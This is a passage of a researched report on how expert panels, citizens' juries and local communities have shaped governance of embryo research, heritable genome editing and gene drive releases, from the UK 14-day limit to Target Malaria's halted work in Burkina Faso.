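The Nuffield Council and Sciencewise, a public dialogue programme, tried to find out more systematically. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes two stages. First, 129 people from 21 groups took part in community conversations, including people researchers often overlook and people with relevant personal experience. Then about 100 people who broadly reflected the British population met six times in February and March 2026 and heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith.

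Participants discussed keeping the limit, moving it, or replacing it with case-by-case decisions, but disagreed about whether it should change. The organisers did not ask them to vote. Most participants wanted some fixed limit in law. They also wanted research to have a clear scientific justification or public benefit, and treated sentience and the ability to feel pain as a line that research must not cross.

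On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a new maximum of 30 days. This would let researchers study how organs begin to form and the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a time limit for each project, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable condition of the licence.

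An expert working group reached this conclusion after considering the dialogue. The council says that its safeguards reflect what participants wanted, and the fixed legal limit clearly does. The dialogue gives much weaker support to the 30-day figure, because participants had not agreed on any extension. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, raises another objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*: people hear about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who stand to gain from it and whose earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. Her objection applies to any citizens' panel that depends on witnesses with a stake in the outcome, though this panel also heard from people outside science.

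The law is unchanged for now. Laboratories still destroy embryos at 14 days, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* attributes this to the law, since technical limits no longer force them to stop.

### Why it lasted

The simplest explanation for the limit's first 25 years is that nobody could break it, because embryos were dying in the laboratory a week before they reached it. In *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022), Greely calls the limit "a truly academic issue" for most of its history. In 2007 Baroness Hooper told the House of Lords that the Act's long survival proved the value of the preparation behind it. Good preparation may have helped the licensing system, which clinics and laboratories had to deal with every day, but the 14-day limit had not yet been tested.

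The 14-day limit was first seriously tested in 2016, and legal force best explains what has happened since. The stem cell society dropped its prohibition within five years, and the British regulator recommended an extension within nine. The statute stayed in place because only Parliament can change it, and Parliament has many other priorities. A legislature this slow would also keep a bad limit in place, and if research beyond 14 days would prevent miscarriages, the delay is harming patients.

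The rule spread partly because it was simple. Over a dozen countries wrote it into law, and American scientists followed it voluntarily. A rule against research on "too developed" embryos would have been much harder to copy or obey. Simplicity doesn't explain the choice of 14, though, since a limit of 10 or 20 days would have been just as easy to count.

The case for mixed membership is weaker. The American board was also mixed, but its recommendation did not gain comparable legal force. Outsiders hold most of the seats at the HFEA, yet they did not defend the limit once scientists wanted to go beyond it. Membership probably mattered more at the beginning, when people might have dismissed a report from a doctor-led committee as self-serving, and later, when it helped make the regulator acceptable to MPs. Warnock's testimony supports this, although, as the philosopher chosen to lead the committee,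 she had an obvious reason to think the choice was a good one.

Warnock opposed an extension and told BioNews that she saw no reason to change the limit so soon after scientists had first kept embryos alive beyond five days. If Parliament chooses 30 days instead, the new limit, like the 14-day limit, will have the early advantage that researchers will probably need years to learn how to keep an embryo alive that long.

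## What have expert summits and citizens' juries achieved on embryo editing?

Britain and many other countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which is a separate matter from Britain's 14-day limit. No worldwide treaty forbids it, so most international guidance has come from expert panels.

These panels began meeting because of CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported trying it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the American and Chinese academies of science and Britain's Royal Society held the first International Summit on Human Genome Editing, in Washington. The organising committee supported laboratory research on embryos under proper oversight, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. But the committee considered heritable genome editing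 irresponsible until scientists had resolved questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

### How the conditions changed

Later expert groups all kept the demand for safety, but they kept changing what they expected of the public.

| Expert group | When doctors could start a pregnancy with an edited embryo | The public's part |
|---|---|---|
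| 2015 summit, Washington | After scientists resolve safety and efficacy and weigh the risks, benefits and alternatives | Reach broad consensus on the proposed use |
| 2017 US academies' committee | In closely supervised trials, for serious disease, with no reasonable alternative, by changing a disease gene to a common healthy version | Contribute to continuing reassessment of risks and benefits |
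| 2018 summit, Hong Kong | Not yet; perhaps later, with independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative and long-term follow-up | No defined role, though someone must consider the effects on society |
| 2020 international commission | After scientists can edit embryos reliably without unwanted changes; at first only for serious single-gene diseases and couples with few or no other options | Hold an extensive dialogue before a country decides |
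| 2021 World Health Organization (WHO) committee | Not at present; the committee concentrated on how countries could govern the technology | Take part in governance |
| 2023 summit, London | Not at this time, because safety standards are unmet and systems of governance are missing | Go on debating whether anyone should use it |

None of the later groups made consensus a condition. The Canadian philosopher Françoise Baylis was among those who saw the 2017 report as a retreat, and they were right about the public's role. The 2015 wording ruled out going ahead in a deeply divided society, however safe the technique became, whereas the 2017 wording let regulators approve a trial while people still disagreed, as long as they kept listening to the public. The tone also changed, because the 2015 committee said doctors should not proceed unless certain things happened, while the 2017 committee described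 the circumstances in which they could. The 2017 committee called for neither immediate use nor a moratorium.

The 2017 committee was stricter, though, about which edits to allow. It confined editing to serious disease and specified what kind of change doctors could make. The summit organisers had not ruled out any purpose, so editing to make children taller could have met their terms if a society agreed to it.

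The consensus condition was also impractical because nobody had said how to recognise a consensus. It was unclear whether each country needed its own or the whole world had to agree, and how large a dissenting minority would prevent one. A condition that no one can show has been met works as a ban, and people who want a ban should have to argue for one openly. It was therefore reasonable for the 2017 committee to replace the condition, but it could have chosen something firmer, such as a vote in each country's legislature. Britain's Parliament had held such a vote on mitochondrial donation in 2015.

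### He Jiankui

The second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, became famous because He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. The organisers had not planned this. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) summarises the case. He Jiankui had used CRISPR on the CCR5 gene, which HIV uses to enter cells, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. Another couple later had a third edited child. In both couples, only the father was HIV-positive. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

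He Jiankui reportedly cited the 2017 report in support of his project, which is the best evidence that its wording did harm. But his experiment failed the report's tests. The embryos had no disease gene to correct, and the edit was meant to add a resistance to HIV that most people lack. Doctors elsewhere can prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing the sperm, although these couples could not get that treatment in China. He Jiankui also worked in secret, without meaningful independent oversight. Chinese guidelines already prohibited what he did. Since he was willing to break those rules, he would probably have ignored the 2015 statement too, so the 2017 wording gave him at most an excuse.

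The experts' response is more open to criticism. Days after the announcement, the Hong Kong organisers condemned the experiment but also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. The 2020 commission then worked out much of that path. Benjamin Hurlbut, one of the critics of Asilomar's legacy, had argued in *Nature* in 2019 that people should ask "whether, not how". That March, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries had called for a fixed-term moratorium, after which each country could decide for itself if it consulted other countries and found broad agreement among its own people. This made the consensus condition easier to apply, because a national government can at least try to find out what its own citizens think.

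Nobody has announced the birth of another edited baby since. The expert statements may have helped by making clear that colleagues would disown anyone who tried. But He Jiankui's prison sentence was probably a stronger deterrent, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Editing also worked badly. The geneticist Dieter Egli and colleagues at Columbia University in New York used CRISPR to cut a mutation out of the EYS gene in embryos, hoping that the embryos would repair the gap by copying the healthy version. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the entire chromosome, as Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times.

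The London summit of March 2023 discussed public engagement but involved little of it. National Academies (2023) lists a civil society session with four speakers, including Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and Sarojini Nadimpally of SAMA, a women's health group. The session shared a 90-minute slot with a panel on whether there are compelling reasons for heritable editing. In *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?*, a campaigner against the technology complains that academics talked about public participation but no members of the public took part in the debate.

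### Australia's jury of citizens

By then two citizens' juries had considered embryo editing. In June 2021, 23 Australians met in Canberra for four days to discuss the conditions under which human genome editing might be acceptable. According to Participedia's *Australian Citizens' Jury on Genome Editing* (2022), the organisers, from two universities, first interviewed 34 experts to identify the issues and then surveyed about 30 other people to map the range of existing opinion. They drew the jury at random, balancing it by opinion as well as by age, sex and similar characteristics. This was a useful precaution, because a group of 23 people can match the census and still include nobody who objects to embryo research.

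The jury made 12 recommendations, which *Genome Editing* (2021) reproduces from the interim report. Many had majority rather than unanimous support. The jurors wanted more research on heritable editing. They said that if a government ever approved its use, heritable editing should be used only to help people have healthy, genetically related children, and members of the public should have a meaningful part in approving each application. They would also allow research on embryos created for that purpose, under stringent regulation.

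The Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?* reports that the jury did not want heritable editing to go ahead until there was more research on safety and more engagement with the community. After four days of study, this cross-section of Australians reached roughly the same position as the expert organisers of the Washington summit in 2015, though the jurors gave the public a more definite role in approving particular uses.

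The organisers found that the jurors had become more interested in the technology and more accepting of it. This might be because they had learned the facts, but it might also reflect the choice of witnesses. The jurors said they needed more time and more witnesses who were critical of genome editing. The organisers thought the jury had not fully worked through the ethics of using embryos or the role of private companies.

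### Britain's jury of patients

Anna Middleton, a genetic counsellor, went to the Hong Kong summit to present research on public trust in genomics, but He Jiankui's announcement overshadowed her session, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *From across the Atlantic, a novel approach to involving the public*. She later led the UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing, which met near Cambridge from 13 to 16 September 2022. It used the methods of a citizens' jury, but its 21 members were people affected by genetic conditions rather than a cross-section of the population. Seven had a genetic condition, nine were parents of someone with one, and five were other close relatives.

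The organisers advertised through patient groups and received 95 eligible applications. They wanted the jury to resemble the people who attend genetics clinics, so they chose more women than men and favoured people of childbearing age. They also deliberately chose many who had considered preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which a clinic tests IVF embryos and implants an unaffected one. They planned for half the jury to come from ethnic minorities, but three Black British people with sickle cell disease or beta thalassaemia withdrew because of illness, and 13 of the 21 who took part were White British. Any panel of patients risks losing members to the illness that qualifies them to take part.

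The jurors discussed whether a UK government should ever consider changing the law to let people edit embryos for serious genetic conditions. The organisers told them to assume that editing would one day work with complete accuracy. This kept the discussion on ethics but removed the objection that had carried most weight with the expert panels.

In the final vote, jurors placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10. Seventeen chose 8 or higher, meaning that the government should at least consider changing the law, with strong guarantees. Two were uncertain but leaned towards yes, and two thought a change might be acceptable in the future but not now. No one chose the bottom of the scale, a permanent no. Wellcome Connecting Science reports the result as 17 to 4, counting the two who leaned towards yes as opponents. One could equally report it as 19 to 2. Since the question was only about "any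 circumstances", one could even call the result unanimous, as the independent evaluators more or less did.

Support grew late in the process. Five jurors chose 9 or 10 on the third day, and 13 did on the fourth. By then they had heard from the outside witnesses, and they spent most of the time in between drafting conditions. Writing their own safeguards may have made jurors more comfortable with changing the law. If so, the figure of 17 reflects support for a legal change with those conditions attached, and quoting it without them misrepresents the jury.

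The package had 15 parts. The jurors wanted editing to be available only when there was no alternative, for a limited set of conditions, through the public health service and never for enhancement. They asked for both edited people and those who had refused editing to be protected from discrimination by insurers. They also wanted patients to have real influence over any change in the law. Most of these points concern what would happen to patients and disabled people in a country that allowed editing, rather than embryos as such. The expert panels had said much less about this.

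### What the evaluators found

For the *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, Curato, Parry and van Dijk observed all four days of the jury and surveyed the jurors. They concluded that the process met the usual standards of fairness, and most jurors agreed. The evaluators disclosed that Curato was also helping to lead a planned global assembly on the subject. They did not examine how the organisers designed the jury beforehand or wrote its report afterwards.

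Their account is more critical than this verdict suggests. Some jurors wondered whether the question's cautious wording had tilted the vote towards yes. Jurors from ethnic minorities repeatedly raised unequal access to healthcare, but it got little discussion at the tables until facilitators asked the experts to bring it up. The pace exhausted people who were already ill, and a few fell asleep. Middleton both led the project and served as one of two counsellors for distressed jurors, so anyone upset by the process might have to confide in a person who was running it.

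The jurors heard from a varied set of witnesses, but not on equal terms. A bioethicist made the case for acting soon in person and answered questions at the tables. The bioethicist who argued for waiting spoke by video from Australia, and other experts answered questions about that case. Esther Fox, who talked about living with a genetic condition and the threat that some people see in editing, also spoke by video because of Covid precautions. Jurors told the evaluators they would have preferred every speaker to be in the room.

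### Does it matter that the jurors were patients?

The organisers chose patients partly to find out whether there was a "patient push" for a new law, and Middleton told the jurors that the question was really one for patients. Genetic Alliance UK, which recruited them, hoped they would develop a "loud and firm voice". People who answer such an invitation are likely to want treatments, and several jurors said they had "skin in the game", so it would be surprising if they had rejected editing outright.

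But patients also raised the objection the jury found hardest to answer. When the jurors tried to define a serious condition, one juror whose illness met the definition asked, "does that seriousness reduce the value of my life?" The report describes a split between people living with a condition and parents whose children had died of one. Those who voted low on the scale worried mainly about how society treats disabled people. A random sample of 21 Britons might have included nobody who could make that argument from experience, so choosing patients probably strengthened the arguments on both sides.

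The Australian jury, whose members were ordinary citizens, was more cautious than the British one, but membership may not explain the difference, because the juries also answered different questions and only the British one was told to assume perfect accuracy. A deliberation in South Africa casts more doubt on the idea that only patients favour editing. In *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing*, Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues (2022) brought together 30 varied members of the public for three evenings online. If editing proved safe and effective, a large majority would allow it to prevent genetic diseases and to give immunity to tuberculosis and HIV. Scientists had condemned He Jiankui's stated aim of HIV immunity as medically unnecessary, but it may look different in a country where millions of people live with the virus.

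Patients' testimony is indispensable on what a disease is like and whether existing options are good enough, but patients should have the same say as everyone else on whether society permits heritable changes at all. The British jurors seem to have accepted this, because they asked for the wider public to join scientists, doctors and patients in any debate about the law.

### Did any government act?

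No government has changed its law on embryo editing because of either jury. In Britain, Wellcome Connecting Science commissioned the jury, and neither Parliament nor the fertility regulator had promised to respond. According to the campaigner's essay, a briefing for policymakers that the organisers had said they were preparing was still unavailable in 2024. The press reported the vote a few days before the London summit, mostly as support for changing the law. In late 2023 the regulator proposed more flexible legislation that could adapt to new techniques without full parliamentary scrutiny each time. The campaigner infers that this was a way to ease embryo editing past public resistance, but nothing connects the proposal to the jury.

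The Australian jurors at least presented their conclusions to officials in person. The University of Canberra, one of the organisers, says the gene technology regulator and the national medical research council received the report well. Nicol, Rudge and colleagues explain in *How Should We Regulate Heritable Human Genome Editing in Australia?* that heritable editing remained prohibited. In 2022 Australia legalised mitochondrial donation, which the jury had supported, but the bill was already before parliament when the jury met.

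The juries were also meant to lead to a global citizens' assembly, which Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Science* that September. It would have at least 100 members, none of them scientists, policymakers or activists in the field, according to the University of Canberra's *DNA altering technology*. They would meet for about a week to consider whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing. The organisers planned to send the recommendations to the heads of the United Nations and the WHO.

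The assembly does not appear to have taken place. Participedia's *Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing* (2021), last updated in 2022, records no meeting or results. CSPO's *Public Deliberations on Human Genome Editing*, a page by an American partner, still describes the assembly as a future event. The pandemic disrupted early planning, and the organisers were still looking for money and partners in 2020. An academic team can run a national jury on a research grant, but a worldwide assembly needs interpreters, travel and recruitment in dozens of countries. No international body had asked for the assembly's advice.

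*Malleable Morality* quotes the bioethicist Alessandro Blasimme, who thinks expert committees can coordinate temporary restraint but "only inclusive deliberation can confer democratic legitimacy" on decisions about humanity's future. His claim about expert committees fits the record fairly well. But the juries did not meet his standard for legitimacy either, since 44 people in two rich countries cannot consent on behalf of humanity. Juries can show which arguments people still find convincing after a few days of scrutiny, and a legislature could use that information.

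### Two appeals in May 2025

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who wrote *CRISPR Democracy*, had meanwhile set up the Global Observatory for Genome Editing as an alternative to the academies' summits. It tries to bring together scientists and people from different cultures, disciplines and walks of life, according to the Royal Society's *Roles and challenges in public engagement* (2023). Its earlier meetings covered topics such as where limits on research come from and how different countries define the beginning of life.

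In May 2025 the Observatory held an international summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a wider range of speakers than the academies had invited. Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025) reports that the summit closed with a call for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. The academies' panels had mostly asked when editing would be safe enough to use. The Observatory wanted people to discuss first what they owe one another as human beings, and to let the answer guide the science. The summit with the wider range of speakers evidently took up a broader question, but its organisers had been asking that question for a decade and would naturally invite people who shared it. A call for a charter also gives a regulator very little to apply to a particular case.

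The same month, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called more narrowly for a 10-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Members of these three gene therapy bodies know the technical risks as well as anyone. They also develop treatments for people already born, and another scandal over edited babies could damage that business. Their interest therefore favoured caution, which makes their appeal more persuasive as evidence about safety than a similar statement from a company that sells embryo editing. The choice of 10 years is harder to defend, because nobody knows whether the technique will be safe by 2035, although it is easier to tell when a date has arrived than when there is "broad societal consensus".

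### Companies and laboratories

Some companies pursued embryo editing despite the appeal. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about a new company, Manhattan Project, which was the first to announce publicly that it planned to create gene-edited babies "in the light, with transparency". Two other American startups, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, were pursuing similar ideas. Bootstrap Bio's technology is meant to eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). Every expert panel since 2017 and both juries had opposed enhancement or excluded it from the uses they would consider.

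Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026. Undark (2026) reports that Tie blamed a conflict between the founders and promptly launched another firm, Origin Genomics, in New York. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September the new firm was testing its methods on cells, aiming to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

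The science had also improved. In June 2026 Egli's team reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage with base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. They altered a gene that regulates cholesterol and two that control a fetal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* reports that delivering the editing tools as ready-made proteins was compatible with normal embryonic development. Later that month the University of Cambridge's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* (2026) reported that researchers there had used base editing to study what a gene does in early embryos.

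Neither team started a pregnancy, so both stayed within what the Washington organisers had accepted in 2015. Alexis Komor, a genome-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, still worries that Egli's group may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" and opened a gateway to enhancement (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos, supported the work. The choice of a cholesterol gene helps explain the worry, because a company could one day offer such an edit to parents whose embryos have no inherited disease. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticises the scientists and the press for making the technology look safer and more inevitable than the evidence warrants.

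If the old technical failures are disappearing, more of the restraint will have to come from law. US law is weaker than it looks, because the clause that stops the drug regulator from considering such pregnancies lapses unless Congress renews it with the budget. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) reports that Tie hopes to get around the federal barrier through "Right to Try" laws, which several states have passed to give patients access to unapproved treatments. The Center, which campaigns against heritable editing, calls this an end run. A state probably cannot authorise what federal law blocks. Laws written for people who are already ill also seem a poor fit for an embryo, which cannot request treatment.

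## Can communities decide whether gene drives are released near them?

Scientists who released a gene drive into wild mosquitoes would be deciding for everyone who lives among them, and nobody could opt out, whereas parents who chose an edited embryo would mainly affect their own family. Advisers on gene drives have therefore had to think harder than most about who must agree to a release.

### The academies' advice

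In June 2016 the US National Academies published *Gene Drives on the Horizon*. Its committee of biologists, risk assessors, ethicists and social scientists was broad but still expert-only. The committee concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to justify releasing a gene drive into the environment, but it supported laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials. According to Think Global Health, it advised ecological risk assessment, phased testing and public engagement in decisions. The committee thought the results of that engagement might matter as much as the scientific results, but it did not say whose view should prevail if a village, a regulator and a neighbouring country disagreed.

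The report had no legal force, but Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium that develops modified mosquitoes, adopted its distinction between communities, stakeholders and publics. *Operationalizing stakeholder engagement for gene drive research in malaria elimination in Africa* (Pare Toe, Dicko and colleagues, 2022) compared the consortium's practice with this report and five other sets of guidance. It found some of the guidance too vague to be much use and some hard to apply. Advice to obtain "household consent", for example, assumed a kind of household that does not always exist in West Africa.

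The advice against release has been followed so far, since nobody has released gene drive mosquitoes in Africa. This has not been hard, because researchers are still testing the insects in cages and large indoor enclosures.

### Mice on two islands

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, was the first to propose building gene drives with CRISPR, in 2013. He also wanted to show that residents could help shape a project before the laboratory work began. He chose to work on Lyme disease on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts. The disease has afflicted 15% of Nantucket's residents, according to CBS News' *Scientists focus on genetically engineering mice to cut Lyme disease transmission*. Ticks pick up the bacterium mostly from white-footed mice, so the plan was to give the mice a protective antibody gene that they would pass on to their young.

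*Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes how the project began. In December 2015, a workshop at MIT brought together ecologists, doctors, ethicists, regulators and representatives of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard. They thought the idea was promising enough to present to residents. In June and July 2016, the researchers presented it to about 30 people at a Nantucket health board meeting, to health officials on Martha's Vineyard, and to about 100 people in a library there. The researchers started experiments only after these meetings.

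Residents heard about three choices. Researchers could make the mice resistant to Lyme disease, ticks or both. They could take the new DNA only from white-footed mice or also from other species. And they could release a great many mice or add a local gene drive, which would spread the immunity from far fewer animals. Esvelt's team refused to build a drive that could spread without limit, because it would probably reach the mainland.

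In a show of hands, people strongly favoured resistance to both Lyme disease and ticks. The team did not hold a similar vote on the source of the DNA, but conversations after the meetings suggested that a smaller majority wanted only mouse DNA. This ruled out a CRISPR drive, which needs genes that mice do not have. The researchers later acknowledged that they might have misread what residents wanted. They had gone into the meetings believing that many people dislike mixing DNA from different species.

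So the islanders' best-known influence on the project rests on a few informal conversations. What they gave up was also limited, since the local drive was still theoretical and the team had already ruled out the more powerful kind. But their preference had a practical drawback. Esvelt told WBUR (*One Step Closer To Making Mice That Fight Lyme, Scientists Ask Nantucket*, 2017) that the team might have to release up to 100,000 mice on Nantucket, which has about 50,000 at the end of a typical winter.

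### Who speaks for Nantucket?

Esvelt promised to abandon the project if the community ever said no. He told WBUR that the world could use an example of researchers "actually walking away", even though it would waste years of work. Appointees of the island's health board formed a steering committee to direct the project, according to MIT Media Lab's *Join us! Nantucket town hall meeting on preventing tick-borne diseases*. An independent safety board would review a trial on another island and report to residents before they decided.

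Malcolm MacNab, chairman of Nantucket's health board, said in MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme* that it would not be fair for the board to decide, and that the project would fail unless the island accepted it. He expected the decision to go to Town Meeting, where the island's registered voters debate and vote on local business in person. Town Meeting has an advantage over most citizens' juries because it is already a recognised way for the island to make collective decisions. Martha's Vineyard, however, has six towns, which might not agree.

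A vote at Town Meeting would still leave out many of the people who get bitten by ticks. Buchthal and colleagues note that summer visitors and part-time residents increase the islands' population about tenfold, and only permanent residents can vote on local matters. Few permanent residents have come to the project's meetings. Graziadei reported in *Plan For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket* that about two dozen people attended one update. The team recruited a vocal sceptic on each island to pass on criticism from neighbours who might not speak up, which is a simple and sensible remedy for poor attendance.

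Residents also contributed knowledge. At a Nantucket meeting, one of them pointed out a possible short-term effect of tick-resistant mice that the scientists had not considered. It might change how the community wants to release the mice. The paper does not describe the effect, but it may be that ticks unable to feed on mice would bite something else for a season, perhaps people. Other residents asked about the animals that eat mice. Timothy Lepore, a doctor who treats dozens of Lyme patients a year and also flies falcons, supports the project but wants proof that it will not harm hawks. On Martha's Vineyard, people worried about snakes and owls, according to the Vineyard Gazette. Any ecologist would have thought of predators, so the effect the scientists had missed is better evidence of what residents can add.

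Residents are less able to check the biological premise that mice are the main source of ticks' infections, so even a community that can reject a release needs independent experts to tell it whether the plan would work. In December 2024 the Vineyard Gazette reported a study in which more of the infected ticks on Martha's Vineyard had fed on shrews than on mice. If shrews are the main source there, immune mice would prevent fewer infections. Allison Snow, an ecologist who attended the meeting of two dozen people, had asked for much more input from other ecologists.

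In October 2024 the researchers told Nantucket's Select Board, the town's executive, that they had bred laboratory mice that inherited immunity to Lyme disease. Graziadei's *Proposal For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket* reported that federal regulators would have to approve a first trial, probably on a small private island. Fox LA's *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution* (2026) reported that researchers were still exploring the idea in June 2026. After ten years of consultation, Nantucket's voters have not had to decide, and nobody has tested Esvelt's promise to walk away.

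### How Target Malaria asked the villages

Target Malaria's task was much harder. The consortium ultimately wants to use gene drives to reduce *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa. It has worked with a public research institute in Bobo-Dioulasso, Burkina Faso, since 2012. It planned to start with modified mosquitoes that had no gene drive, and in July 2019 it released 6,400 sterile males in the village of Bana.

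The researchers asked individuals for consent when they collected mosquitoes in people's homes. At first they did this in writing every month, but residents grew tired of the paperwork, so the researchers switched to one written form a year and a spoken reminder at each visit. For a release, they wanted the agreement of the village as a whole.

That raised the question of who could agree on a village's behalf. In the Burkinabè villages where the project worked, the founding families' descendants hold customary rights to the land and dominate the official positions of power. Later settlers take part in village life but have no place in the chiefdom, and women are often excluded too. The project's social scientists studied how the villages made decisions, then asked people outside the chiefdom whether they accepted the procedure. This was a reasonable compromise between respecting local custom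 and including everyone. But a settler who can farm only as long as the founding families allow it may not feel free to object to a procedure that the chief supports.

Bana also had a monitoring committee. The village leaders proposed its members, who had to include women, young people, residents from different parts of the village and at least one person who could read and write. The members observed the release and the later recapture of mosquitoes, and answered questions at a village meeting.

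Target Malaria set up a separate group for national organisations in 2017, including some that opposed the research. Two critical members, one of them the group's coordinator, left in 2019 because the project had announced the exact date of the release only a few days in advance. The two also ran a petition against it, with support from a network of international organisations. The project went back to the villagers, who signed a new agreement. Target Malaria later concluded that it should have shared the likely timing earlier, even while the date was uncertain.

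Most of this account comes from Pare Toe and colleagues, who worked on the project, and they acknowledge that nobody outside it had evaluated its engagement. Still, they report some embarrassing episodes. In Mali in 2014, researchers spent a night with lamps on empty land between two villages and frightened residents who believed that spirits lived there. The team apologised and now consults the neighbours even when the land it plans to work on is unpopulated.

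### Eleven days in August 2025

The next step was a mosquito whose offspring are almost all male. Only female mosquitoes bite, so a shortage of females could eventually reduce malaria. These mosquitoes had no gene drive either, and the change would die out over time.

Target Malaria reports that the National Biosafety Agency authorised the release on 11 July 2025, the environmental agency gave a favourable opinion four days later, the health research ethics committee approved it, and the villages at the field sites agreed. On 11 August researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan.

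A week later the authorities told the team to stop work, and judicial police arrived at the institute. Police sealed the offices and laboratories as crime scenes and searched everyone in case they had mosquitoes in their pockets, according to minutes of a later meeting between the researchers and the science minister, cited in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended all the project's activities in the country. The scientists killed the mosquitoes remaining in the laboratory, and a government team sprayed Souroukoudingan with insecticide.

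The biosafety agency that authorised the release worked under the technical supervision of the same ministry that ended the project six weeks later. Jonathan Kayondo, who leads Target Malaria's work in Uganda, said his colleagues "were not operating illegally" (Nakkazi, 2025, *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*).

### Why the villagers' agreement was not enough

In its statement, as APA News reported it, the ministry said that officials had sealed the facilities and would destroy the remaining samples. It gave no reason for the decision, so any explanation is partly guesswork. A new scientific finding seems unlikely to have prompted it, because the government had approved the release only weeks before and has not pointed to any harm from it.

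National politics is a more likely explanation. The military officers who took power in Burkina Faso in 2022 present themselves as defenders of the country's sovereignty against foreign influence. The Gates Foundation, an American charity, funded the project, and Imperial College London was a leading partner. Critics abroad had called African gene drive projects neocolonial, as in the title of the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk article *Neocolonial Experiment*. The scientists in Bobo-Dioulasso worked at a Burkinabè public institute, but this evidently did not protect them.

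The foreign money also made the villagers' agreement less useful as a defence. Target Malaria had studied how the villages made decisions, helped to design the consent procedure and then reported that it worked. The villagers may have agreed freely, but a suspicious minister could see their agreement as something the project had produced for itself. An independent body that ran the consultation and published the result might have been more convincing, though probably not to a government determined to stop the project.

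Organised opponents gave the government arguments it could adopt. A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology objected that the project imported mosquito eggs from London and Italy and planned to introduce gene drives later. It warned that gene drives might wipe out a species and have irreversible effects, and called for safer alternatives. The villagers had agreed to one release of mosquitoes that would soon disappear, while the coalition objected to the gene drive work that the release was preparing for. Both positions were reasonable, and the villagers' agreement did not resolve the coalition's objection.

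False claims probably contributed too, but it is hard to tell how much. Think Global Health complains of "speculative rumors" about gene drives and of campaigners who vividly describe the risks of using them but not the risks of doing nothing. The mosquitoes in Souroukoudingan did not carry a gene drive, as the ministry said, so any claim that they did was false. But the coalition's central claim was true, because gene drives were the project's stated goal, so correcting every rumour would not have resolved the main disagreement.

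The coalition's call for other methods looks stronger in hindsight. Without gene drives, Burkina Faso's malaria deaths fell from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, and cases fell by 32%, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). But the country still had about 7.3 million cases, and the improvement may not last. Cases in Ethiopia rose by 2.9 million between 2023 and 2024, and some mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides.

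### Who claims the decision now

The government of Burkina Faso has shown that it can overrule both its own regulators and the villages. The African Union also claims leadership on the issue for the continent. In 2018 its panel on emerging technologies called gene drive mosquitoes a promising option, and African ministers and the union's Executive Council later endorsed that view, according to Unitaid. But the endorsement did not keep Burkina Faso's government from stopping even a release of mosquitoes without a gene drive.

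Researchers elsewhere in Africa are still working on gene drives. In June 2026, scientists at a conference in Arusha, Tanzania, backed gene drive mosquitoes as a promising way to eliminate malaria (allAfrica, *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria*, 2026). Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute has worked with Imperial College to develop mosquitoes that block the malaria parasite and could carry a drive, and it keeps them in containment. Uganda's Target Malaria team has no release planned, and Mali has left the consortium for unclear reasons.

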